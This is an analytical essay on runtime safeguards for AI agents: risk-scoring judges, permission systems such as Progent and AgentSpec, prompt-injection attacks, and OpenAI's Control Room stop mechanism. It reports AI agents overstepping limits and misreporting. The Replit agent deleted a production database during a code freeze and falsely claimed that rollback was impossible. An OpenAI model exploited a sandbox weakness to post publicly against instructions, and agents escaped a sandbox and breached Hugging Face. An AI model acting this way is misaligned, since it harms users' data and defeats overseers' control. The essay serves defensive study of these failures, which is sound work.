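The rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is also a safety property, because the violation happens when the assistant sends the email. The gate could enforce it exactly if the judge, a classifier that detects personal data in emails, never made a mistake.

A judge typically gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of violations that get through) but raises the false-block rate (the share of permitted actions that the gate blocks).

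Ray derives a limit on this trade-off between misses and false blocks from a statistical result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. For any given information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate. A gate reaches this minimum by ranking actions by how many times more likely the information would be for a violation than for a permitted action, and blocking those at the top. Combining judges that use the same information cannot improve on this minimum.

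A judge can improve on this limit only if it receives more information. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The calls in each pair and their accompanying text were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted data that a tool had returned. A judge that received only the call could do no better than chance (50%). Given the instruction's source as well, a model with 7 billion weights ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion weights reached only 56.1%.

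Ray also compared 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. The items were 97 ordinary user requests and 35 possible attacker goals. Each judge was measured by how often it scored a randomly chosen attacker goal above a randomly chosen user request, which a perfect judge would do 100% of the time and a useless one 50%. The judges ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%, and larger models were not consistently better.

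These scores gave poor tradeoffs when Ray set thresholds to meet a target miss rate. He chose each threshold on half of the items and tested it on the other half.

- With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything, because there were too few known violations to justify a higher threshold.
- With a target of 10%, a judge called Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the violations but blocked 78% of the permitted requests.
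- With a target of 20%, the same judge missed 13.8% of the violations, but the sample was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%.

The judge still did better than chance at the 10% target, since a gate that blocked 78% of items at random would miss 22% of violations. But few people would keep using an assistant that refused three quarters of their legitimate requests.

The test was harder than many real cases, because the judges saw only short instructions without the history of the run. They did much better on 60 tool calls that Ray wrote himself. At the 10% target, a judge with 7 billion weights missed 6.4% of the violations in that set and blocked only 3% of the permitted calls. The same judge can also perform very differently on different test sets. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier made for real products, missed 15% of the violations in Ray's set and 46% of those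 from AgentDojo, with a false-block rate of about 10% in both. A company that wants to know how well a judge will detect personal data in its emails therefore has to test it on such emails.

### How misses add up

A miss rate that looks acceptable for one action can be unacceptable for a long run. Let *q* be the share of proposals that violate the rule, β the judge's miss rate, and *H* the number of steps in the run, with one proposal at each step. The probability that a given step contains a violation that gets through is *q*β. If the steps are independent, the probability that this happens at none of them is (1 − *q*β)^*H*. The risk of at least one missed violation is therefore

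1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*.

Suppose 2% of the assistant's proposals violate the rule, the judge misses 10% of violations, and a run has 500 steps. On average, a run contains ten violations, and the judge misses one of them. Some runs have several misses and others have none, so the risk of at least one miss in a run is about 63%. The table shows how this risk changes with the miss rate and the length of the run.

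| Miss rate | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a run is ten times longer, a judge must be about ten times better to give the same protection. Systems that work for longer without supervision therefore need much better judges to keep the risk of a missed violation from rising. An exact check has a miss rate of zero, so the risk stays at zero however long the run is. Exact rules should therefore replace parts of vague ones where possible. For example, the company could forbid the assistant from attaching any file from the personnel folder to an outside email, though the judge would still have to check the text of the email for personal data.

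The formula assumes that steps are independent. Without that assumption, the rates in the example are compatible with any risk between 0.2% and 100%. The risk is low if the misses all fall in the same few runs, but those runs would then go very badly. Misses could cluster this way if the assistant kept sending the same kind of email and the judge failed to recognise it every time.

Ray gives a method for guaranteeing a maximum risk without assuming independence. To limit the risk for the whole run to δ, the company uses a collection of known violations to set the threshold so that the expected miss rate at each step is at most δ/*H*. These violations have to be statistically similar to those that will occur in use. The guarantee holds on average over possible collections, so a company with an unrepresentative one could face a higher risk.

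This can require a lot of data. To keep the risk to 5% over 500 steps, the expected miss rate must be at most 0.01%. With fewer than 9,999 known violations, the method blocks everything, and few companies have that many examples of their assistant leaking personal data. If the company has records of whole runs, it can calibrate on those instead, which removes the factor of *H*. In principle, 19 runs could then be enough for a 5% target, but they would have to resemble future runs in every relevant way, including how many violations occur and how the judge scores them.

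None of these guarantees holds when someone can deliberately alter what the judge sees, unless the company has verified a limit on how much such changes can raise the miss rate.

### What happens after a block

The calculations so far treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent that receives an error message may then propose something else. To measure how a gate affects a working agent, Ray ran a small model through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions: no gate, a lenient gate, and a strict gate. In each episode, the agent had a task to complete, and the data it read contained a malicious instruction. The lenient gate used a judge with 7 billion weights and a high threshold, while the strict gate used a judge with 3 billion weights and a lower threshold.

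| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most of the attacks, but the agent completed about 30% fewer tasks. The lenient gate reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks across all the tasks was not statistically significant. The gates used different judges and different thresholds, so the comparison does not show that smaller judges are safer.

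Much of the lost work was in the 560 episodes of general office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate blocked 85% of the calls in these episodes and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. On banking tasks, it blocked 91% of calls and reduced successful attacks from 12 to zero, while task completion fell only from 38.2% to 37.5%. The share of calls blocked therefore doesn't reliably show how much work is lost. All these figures come from a weak agent that failed most of its tasks even without a gate, and a stronger one could lose more or less.

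Good results on fixed items did not guarantee a good gate either. Gemma-2-9B ranked violations above permitted requests 81.3% of the time in the earlier comparison, but when Ray used it as a gate on banking and messaging tasks, none of the three thresholds tested reduced successful attacks significantly. At the strictest threshold on the banking tasks, it blocked 35% of calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9, while task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

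Ray explains why no amount of data from an agent without a gate can settle how well a gate will work. Suppose two agents behave identically when nothing blocks them, but after a block, one stops proposing violations while the other sometimes tries a new one. A gate that must prevent every violation needs to block the first agent only once, but it has to block the second again whenever it tries a new violation. Records of the two agents without a gate would be identical, so a company could not use them to tell which agent it had.

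Ray also looked for this effect in the experiment by rerunning 389 of the episodes and comparing each one with and without a gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can send an agent down a different, harmful path. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than he suggests, because results varied between runs even when nothing else changed. Without any gate, 45 attacks succeeded in these episodes in the first run and 38 in the second. The same variation may account for some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate. Comparing two sets of runs without a gate would show how much of the effect it explains.

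If blocking does affect later proposals, a gate can do better by remembering what it blocked. Ray illustrates this with an invented model in which an agent gets at most two attempts:

- The first proposal gets a high risk score 40% of the time. Of the proposals with a high score, 80% are violations, compared with 20% of those with a low score.
- If the gate allows the first proposal, the episode ends. If it blocks the proposal, the agent makes a second one, which always gets the same score.
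- The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first had a high score, but only 2% of the time if the first had a low score.

Here the first proposal's score is very informative and the second's is useless. Ray calculated how many permitted proposals per episode a gate would have to block, on average, to keep the risk of a violation at 5%. A gate that stores the first score has to block 0.55, one that uses only the current score and the attempt number 0.86, and one that applies the same threshold to both attempts 1.14.

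## Which failures do runtime limits make rarer, and which do they leave?

A runtime limit can stop a failure only if the failure requires an action that the rules forbid, or more of a permitted action than a budget allows. Limits therefore make it rarer for the office assistant to pay a stranger, which is forbidden, or to pay the same bill every hour, which repeats a permitted action too many times. But the payment rules have no effect if the assistant assures the finance director that a forged invoice is genuine, because that takes only an ordinary email.

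### Runaway loops and spending

A budget such as the token cap in Ye and Tan's contracts can end a runaway loop, but it has to count the resource that costs money. Li and colleagues found an example when they tested their gate, VIGIL, on published "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. One NVIDIA skill for submitting jobs to a shared cluster of graphics processors set no limit on retries, and when an evaluation failed, the agent kept resubmitting the job. The test used dummy programs, so the loop cost nothing, but NVIDIA acknowledged that it was a real cost concern.

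A submission is one short command, so a cap on the agent's tokens could allow a great many submissions. A cap on submissions or processor hours would end the loop much sooner.

Budgets don't prevent waste that stays below the cap. They can also cause a smaller problem by halting an agent before it finishes its work. If the agent was moving records from one database to another, the records may end up split between the two.

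### The Replit case

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

Software teams usually keep two separate databases: a production database, which holds the real records, and a development database, which holds test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from production. The agent was therefore able to delete production data, which its work did not require.

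The code freeze and the order to show changes were only instructions to the model, and the agent's database account still had permission to change or delete production data. Without that permission, the database would have refused the deletion, whether the agent gave the command directly or ran a script containing it. Nobody would have needed to predict why the agent might go wrong. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, because it is more output from the same model.

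Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's fixes included automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback (restoring an earlier version of the data), and a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad's claim that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically".

That is right about direct commands, but a development agent also writes code that people later release to production, where the code runs with permissions the agent lacks. If the agent wrote a faulty database update and nobody noticed before the release, the update could delete the same records. Rollback helps in these cases by reducing the loss afterward, and Lemkin did get his data back.

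### Rules about destructive actions

Forbidding a development agent from deleting production data is easy because its work never requires it. Many other actions are destructive only in some circumstances. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for such cases, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when a robot is about to pour a liquid, the software checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if the target is not listed. Other responses include asking the user and having the model reconsider.

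In tests, robot agents received hazardous instructions, such as to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. Without rules, the agents carried out between 0% and 79% of these instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, they carried out none in any of the ten hazard categories, but their completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Wang and colleagues also gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs as a user would, releasing 58 as harmless and blocking 275. They report that AgentSpec stops over 90% of unsafe runs. This figure appears to count the 58 harmless programs as unsafe, but it would still be about 90% without them. The checks took under 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run.

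These results are weak evidence about cases like Replit's, because the coding agent didn't attempt any of the 30 tasks that involved deleting sensitive files. Wang and colleagues also wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the scores show only that rules can stop dangers their writers already know about.

OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from a tenth of the examples to test how such rules would do on unfamiliar cases. On the remaining cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and 71% of the robot hazards. Some rules recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples. Another rule banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant.

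### Instructions planted in documents

Security researchers call an attack through planted instructions indirect prompt injection. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The tasks are to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a messaging service. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. A misled agent obeys it and then posts the summary as requested, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

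Progent is a permission system in which the list of allowed calls changes with the task:

1. Before the agent reads any email, a language model writes a policy from the user's request. At first, the policy allows only a search for Alice's email, and the gate blocks every other call.
2. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new policy.
3. A solver, which is a program that decides logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked.
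4. If it would not, the new policy takes effect immediately. If it would, the change needs approval.

The tools for reading recent emails and posting to Slack therefore need approval, as would a tool for sending email to the attacker. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can restrict posts to that account without anyone's approval.

Shi and colleagues proved that the set of allowed calls cannot grow without approval. In their tests on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents' success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, but they do not report how much time Progent adds. These agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that resists these attacks better, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 6.8%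 without Progent and 0.5% with it.

The attacks failed mostly because the model that wrote the policy chose sensible rules, not because of the proof. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically, so an attacker only had to fool that model. Even a policy written once from the user's request and never updated reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

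When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues assumed this person would recognise and refuse dangerous changes, which real users may not do. But only 6% of the updates needed approval, so careful review may be practical.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's result could cause Progent's update step to relax the rules. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks of this kind, and the success rate rose only marginally. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well Progent would resist other attacks.

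CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, restricts the agent's plan as well as its calls. As Shi and colleagues describe it, CaMeL derives the program's flow from the user's request, so untrusted data cannot change it. The office assistant would set the plan "read the invoice, then pay the supplier" before opening the invoice. The invoice could still supply a false amount, but it could not add an email to the plan.

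Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful, but they don't say how much less and didn't include CaMeL in their tests. One possible reason is that the steps the user wants can be in an untrusted email, as with Alice's to-do list.

### Leaks of data

An agent can leak data only if it can both read the data and send it to someone who should not have it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

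Recipient lists and network isolation can block a leak to an unapproved destination. But if the office assistant is allowed to write to the printing firm, it can still put a customer's bank details in a letter, and only a judge could catch that.

Restricting what the agent can read is more reliable. An assistant that has never had access to the salary file, or to anyone's account of it, cannot reveal its contents, but it also can't answer the finance director's questions about salaries.

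### Testing the systems on the same runs

AgentSpec and Progent evaluate each call when the agent proposes it and keep little or no record of earlier calls. To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues tested both systems, and a language model acting as a judge, on the 152 runs they had used to test VIGIL. The agent had broken a rule in 72 of those runs.

| System | Violations found (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
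|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Many of these violations depended on an earlier step, such as a missing validation. Progent flagged more than half of the harmless runs because it blocks every call its policy does not list, and the written rules seldom listed every safe command. The gap nearly disappeared on AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals an attack. There, VIGIL found 99% of the violations, AgentSpec 97% and Progent 95%.

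The test of 152 runs probably favours VIGIL. Its designers excluded violations they could not identify from the record of the run, which VIGIL relies on. They also translated the rules for AgentSpec and Progent themselves, approximating any rule that depended on history.

VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per run: 4.1 for a language model to translate the written rules and 0.3 for the exact check. Li and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete with VIGIL blocking its calls.

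### Proofs and measurements

Progent's proof about the list of allowed calls does not guarantee that those calls are harmless. VIGIL's exact final check depends on a complete record and a correct rule, and Li and colleagues found cases without a complete record and cases without a correct rule.

In one case, the agent ran a script that packed files into an unencrypted archive and deleted the originals. The rule required an integrity check before the deletion, but the packing and deletion both happened inside the script, so the record did not show them and VIGIL missed the violation. In another case, the translation of a rule about bulk changes to a calendar left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

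Wang and colleagues describe AgentSpec as having strong safety guarantees, but all their evidence comes from measurements. The low attack rates for Progent and the detection rates for VIGIL are also measurements. Measurements can show whether a rule prevents actual harm only in cases like those tested. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but it guarantees only that the system follows its rule.

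### Harm through permitted actions

Shi and colleagues removed two attacks from AgentDojo's travel tasks before they tested Progent. These attacks misled the agent into choosing a legitimate hotel other than the one the user should have got. The user had asked for a hotel, so a rule about which tools the agent may use could not distinguish the attack from the task. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it, and that a person would be fooled too. That seems a fair reason to exclude the attacks from a test of permissions, but the user still ends up in the wrong hotel, and the 1.0% attack rate does not include such harm.

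The office assistant could similarly pay £450 for a £400 job because an approved supplier inflated the bill. The payment cap limits how much the company can lose this way, but this payment breaks none of the gate's rules.

### False or manipulative content

After the Replit agent deleted the database, it told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the data. Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked, according to LatestLY. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could have restored. Database permissions can't prevent false claims like these, because the agent made them in ordinary chat messages.

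A message can manipulate someone without containing anything false. The office assistant might send the finance director ten accurate emails about late payments but leave out the two forged invoices that the cap had blocked. Misled by the omission, the director could then raise the cap.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

In one of Li and colleagues' tests, an agent opened a spreadsheet in a mode that loads calculated values instead of formulas, and then saved it. Either step is harmless alone, but together they erased the formulas. The skill the agent was using, published by Anthropic, contained a warning against this.

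A gate that tracks earlier steps can block the save, but only if someone has foreseen the harmful combination of steps and written a rule against it.

### Agents that act together

Several agents can together produce a forbidden result even if each one obeys its own limits. Suppose one agent can read staff files but not email outsiders, and another can email outsiders but not read staff files. The first writes an employee's salary in a shared planning note, and the second copies the note into an email to a client. The client learns the salary even though neither agent exceeded its permissions.

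Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and found that testing agents separately can miss problems that arise when they work together. Some behaviour appears only when agents are combined, and outputs that are valid separately can conflict. When an agent passes a test by itself, that is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well in a group.

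Applying one policy to a whole group of agents helps. Shi and colleagues put a single Progent policy around a coordinating agent and six specialists, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. Those attacks needed calls that the policy could forbid. The salary, however, leaked in a permitted letter, so stopping that leak would also require tracking where the information came from or checking what the letter said.

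### Operators who misuse the system or loosen its limits

The tests of Progent assume that the user is honest. A dishonest bookkeeper could add her own company to the list of approved suppliers and tell the office assistant to pay it £2,000 a day. The gate would check every payment correctly and allow it.

Honest operators can also weaken limits. Li and colleagues recorded some of their test runs using the "bypassPermissions" setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was reasonable because they wanted to see what the agent would do. But a programmer might turn on such a setting to finish an urgent job and forget to turn it off, so that the agent would do real work without permission checks.

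A company can require a second person to approve changes to the limits. This makes both problems less likely, unless the second person is careless or takes part in the fraud.

| Failure | Limits that act on it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway loops and spending | A budget on the resource that costs money | Waste below the cap and unfinished work |
| Destructive mistakes | Withheld permissions, rules about specific actions, and rollback to reduce the loss | Damage through released code, and dangers that no rule describes |
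| Planted instructions | A list of calls the task needs, or a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text | False information that affects permitted calls |
| Leaks of data | Restrictions on files, recipients and network connections | Sensitive content sent to permitted recipients |
| Harm through permitted actions | Budgets, which limit its size | Any harm that fits within the budget |
| False or manipulative content | A fallible judge | Whatever the judge misses |
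| Permitted steps that add up | A gate that checks the history of the run | Combinations without a rule, and steps hidden in scripts |
| Agents acting together | One gate around the whole group | Information passed through permitted channels |
| Misuse or loosening by an operator | A second person's approval for changes to the limits | Carelessness or collusion by the people who approve |

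## Can a limit stop a failure before it escalates?

A failure that gets past a company's rules may still do little harm if something ends it early. A limit can act before an action takes effect, while actions accumulate, or after someone raises an alarm. If the office assistant pays the same £400 invoice every hour, a gate that recognises duplicate invoices blocks the second payment, while the daily cap of £2,000 blocks nothing until the sixth. An alarm lets the bookkeeper shut the assistant down, but only after she notices that money is missing.

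### Irreversible actions

If an action is irreversible, only a check beforehand can prevent its harm. A limit of 100 emails a day still allows the first email, which may reveal a salary to a client. An alarm would come after the client has received it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's own research in which a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, but under the contest's rules entrants were supposed to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude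 Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

The leak did little damage because the post contained a useful training method, but anyone who had read the post would still know the method after it was closed. Stopping the model would have helped only during the hour before it posted.

Checking an action beforehand also has a weakness, because the check must recognise that the action is harmful. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested a strict gate for a coding agent's file changes. A change goes ahead only if it passes every mandatory check, and a check that gives no answer counts as a failure. Another company's model wrote 124 new test cases blind, and the gate let through 35 of the 79 that contained a planted fault. None of the checks detected these faults, so combining the checks differently would not have caught them. The cases are synthetic, so they don't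 show how often such a gate would fail in real use.

### Losses that nobody notices

A budget can limit the damage from a fault that no check detects, because it only has to count. If the software permits at most *N* actions of some kind, and each can cost at most *c*, then

total loss ≤ *N* × *c*.

This bound holds however long the failure goes unnoticed, but only if *N* is a final total, and many budgets renew. If the assistant keeps paying the printer while the bookkeeper is away for ten days, the daily cap allows £20,000 to go out. Also setting a monthly cap of £5,000 would limit the loss to that amount in any one month, no matter how long she was away.

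The bound is also useless if *c* is very large. A cap of 50 database commands a day would not have stopped the Replit agent from deleting a production database, because a single command can delete everything. A cap on the number of actions works best when each action can do little harm.

### OpenAI's Control Room

Some systems are built to act after an alarm. OpenAI announced one on 9 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks the jobs that run models across its research infrastructure and can stop them quickly. These jobs include training experiments, evaluations and data processing.

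ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A researcher's code registers a job with Control Room and receives an identifier for it. The registration links the job to an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.
2. Whenever the code needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
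3. Before producing any output, the engine asks Control Room whether the job still has authorisation.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room denies the request and the engine produces nothing.

The researcher's code keeps running after the stop but can't get any more output from the model, so the stop doesn't rely on that code to shut itself down. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers research code a poor place for critical protections because many teams write it and it changes often. The inference engines share a small number of uniform code paths, so a check there is easier to apply to every request.

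Control Room is structured as a gate, since the engine must check for authorisation before it produces each output. But the check only tests whether someone has stopped the job, so a job that is doing serious harm stays authorised until a person or a monitor intervenes.

The system fails closed, so an engine that cannot get an answer from Control Room refuses the request. CIOL, a technology news site, reports that this already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and that the company expected to cover the remaining research within days. OpenAI also searches continuously for unauthorised engines that might bypass the check. Control Room does not cover OpenAI's public products, which have separate systems for taking models offline.

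### The time before the instruction

OpenAI says a job's output ends at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop it. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of this figure. The delay comes from a cache of recent authorisations, which lets the system handle a large volume of requests. An engine can presumably keep using a stored authorisation for a short time after someone has stopped the job. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

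The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do. In September 2026, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions, which led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models. By CIOL's account, a monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the model's request, and a person acknowledged it about 3 minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left people unsure whether it should have stopped.

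The 35 seconds were less than 0.4% of the roughly 2 hours and 42 minutes between the request and the stop, so faster decisions would have saved far more time than a faster switch. Control Room could help because it can now stop a job on a signal from a monitor, without waiting for a person. If that had happened in September, the run could have ended within about 13 minutes of the request.

Even successful detection takes time. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, for its most advanced training runs, OpenAI has another model review an agent's recent work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its progress. The company is moving towards reviews at most 30 minutes apart. Monitors can also miss misbehaviour. When OpenAI replayed some of its long-running model's past misbehaviour with new safeguards, the safeguards missed an attempt to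 end every process the model was allowed to end on its machine. OpenAI rated the attempt as low in severity, and the command timed out before it could run.

### A thousand agents

A short delay can allow a great many actions. Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action every two seconds, which makes 500 actions per second. In 35 seconds they take

500 × 35 = 17,500 actions.

If the agents first work unnoticed for 12 minutes, they take another 360,000. If the whole delay is as long as the one in September, the total is about 4.9 million. In general, agents that act at a rate *r* take

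*r* × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

actions before an alarm ends their work.

The table compares this with other limits in the worst case, where every action the agents propose is forbidden. The judge misses 1% of violations, and the shared cap allows 2,000 actions in total.

| Limit | Forbidden actions after 35 seconds | After one hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,500 | 1.8 million |
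| Instruction to stop at the outset, with a 35-second delay | 17,500 | 17,500 |
| Gate with a judge | 175 | 18,000 |
| Gate with an exact rule | 0 | 0 |
| Shared cap | 2,000 | 2,000 |

An exact rule is best where one exists. The judge does well at first, but it still lets through five violations per second, and within an hour these outnumber the violations that the delayed stop allowed. The cap takes effect after four seconds, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. The whole group has to share one cap, because separate caps of 2,000 would allow the 1,000 agents two million actions in total.

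A cap on all actions would be impractical here. The agents normally take 43 million actions a day, so a cap of 2,000 would end their legitimate work in four seconds too. A cap high enough for a day's work would hardly restrain a failure. A company could instead cap a rare and risky kind of action. If the agents normally send 200 emails to outsiders each day, a shared daily cap of 300 would leave room for their work and limit a runaway mailing to 300 messages.

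The figure of 17,500 also holds only if each action needs new output from a model. An agent can write a short script that deletes 10,000 files, and ordinary software will run it without further output from the model.

### Failures that escalate slowly

Stopping a failure late can still prevent most of the harm if the failure takes time to grow. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox and later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterwards replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

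Even if people had then taken two and a half hours to act, as they did in September, they would have stopped the agents with more than a day to spare. That would have prevented the break-in, though not the first escape. This is the best argument for a stop mechanism that acts only after an alarm.

OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, points out that nobody has published an independent validation. It also reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during the July evaluations, so the alert shows what the new system could have done with that record. The 30 hours were specific to those agents and that target, and agents that could get in within 20 minutes would have finished before the alert.

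### What stopping leaves behind

Stopping an agent prevents its next action, but the effects of its earlier actions can continue. The office assistant might set up a standing order that pays the printer £400 a week. After the company shuts the assistant down, the bank keeps paying. A gate on the assistant's tool calls can't block the later payments, because the assistant isn't making them. The company has to find the standing order and cancel it.

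Processes on other machines cause the same problem. An agent may have scheduled a program to run every night on a rented server, and that program would keep running without the agent. The agent may also have started another agent. In one of OpenAI's replayed cases, the long-running model launched a session of Codex, the company's coding agent, with a permissive setting that it did not need. Control Room stops every model working under one job identifier, but it would not stop a second agent whose requests carried a different identifier.

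Copies are harder to deal with. If the assistant has sent the customer list to an outside server, deleting the company's own copy does not undo the leak, and the company may never learn how many other copies exist. A stolen password is easier to deal with because the company can change it. The worst case for a system like Control Room would be a copy of the model on someone else's computer, where the inference engine would not require authorisation.

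A full shutdown therefore includes revoking credentials, cancelling scheduled work and searching other machines for processes the agent started. The gate's log of the agent's actions makes this much easier.

### Rollback and staged execution

Rollback, which recovered Lemkin's data in the Replit case, works well for files and databases that the company controls, if the company keeps backups that the agent cannot reach. But restoring a backup discards the good work done since it was made. If an agent corrupts the order database at noon and the last backup is from midnight, the company loses the morning's orders. If nobody notices a failure for two months, the damage may be in every backup the company still has.

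Rollback cannot undo effects outside the company's own systems. The company can restore its records to their state before a payment, but the printer still has the money and may refuse to refund it.

Staged execution delays the irreversible step or divides it into parts. The company could hold each day's payments in a queue until five o'clock, and anyone could cancel them before then at no cost. People could then respond to an alarm by stopping the payment, but only if it stays in the queue longer than it takes to detect the problem, decide what to do and cancel. A three-hour hold would have been long enough to cover the delays in September, but a one-minute hold would not.

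Working in batches helps when an error affects many items in the same way. If the assistant is sending a new price list to 10,000 customers, it can send it to 50, wait a day for complaints, and then send it to the rest. A wrong price then reaches 50 people instead of 10,000. Batching doesn't catch an error that affects only one of the later customers. OpenAI used the same approach with its long-running model, which it first gave to a limited group inside the company. After the model misbehaved, OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and restored limited use.

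Some work cannot be delayed. An assistant that answers customers' urgent questions is of little use if each reply waits in a queue for three hours.

### The cost of a stop

People hesitate to stop a service when others depend on it, and this hesitation adds to the time it takes to decide. Suppose that a pause costs *C*, that the alarm is correct with probability *p*, and that the pause would then prevent further harm of *H*. On average, pausing is worthwhile if

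*p* × *H* > *C*.

If pausing the office assistant for an afternoon costs £200 in late work, and a real failure would cost another £2,000, the company should pause it whenever the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being correct. If the assistant also runs the payroll and pausing it would cost £1,500, the threshold rises to 75%. The same evidence can therefore justify pausing one service but not another.

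A company can lower *C* in advance. Control Room can stop one job and leave the others running, so a false alarm doesn't have to interrupt the whole laboratory. The monitor for OpenAI's long-running model pauses a session and alerts the user, who can continue the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

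Failing closed also does less harm in research than in a service that people rely on. If Control Room breaks down, researchers lose some hours of work, but if a hospital's system for preparing medication orders breaks down and refuses everything, patients may miss doses. In Zabolotnii's example of such a system, an order that needs a clinician's review never goes ahead automatically just because the clinician is busy. The software either holds the order in a safe state or ends the attempt, and the rules name a person responsible for the fallback.

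For a hospital, that fallback has to be another way of getting medicine to patients, such as a pharmacist who can prepare orders without the AI system. Keeping enough trained staff for this is expensive, especially if the system rarely fails. But without them, stopping the system would put patients at risk, so the hospital's staff would have a strong reason to leave it running during an alarm.

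## What did the incidents of 2026 show about real boundaries?

In 2026, AI agents escaped several environments that their developers had built to isolate them. The best-documented cases happened while companies were training or testing models, so they are evidence of how isolation performs under unusually hard conditions.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

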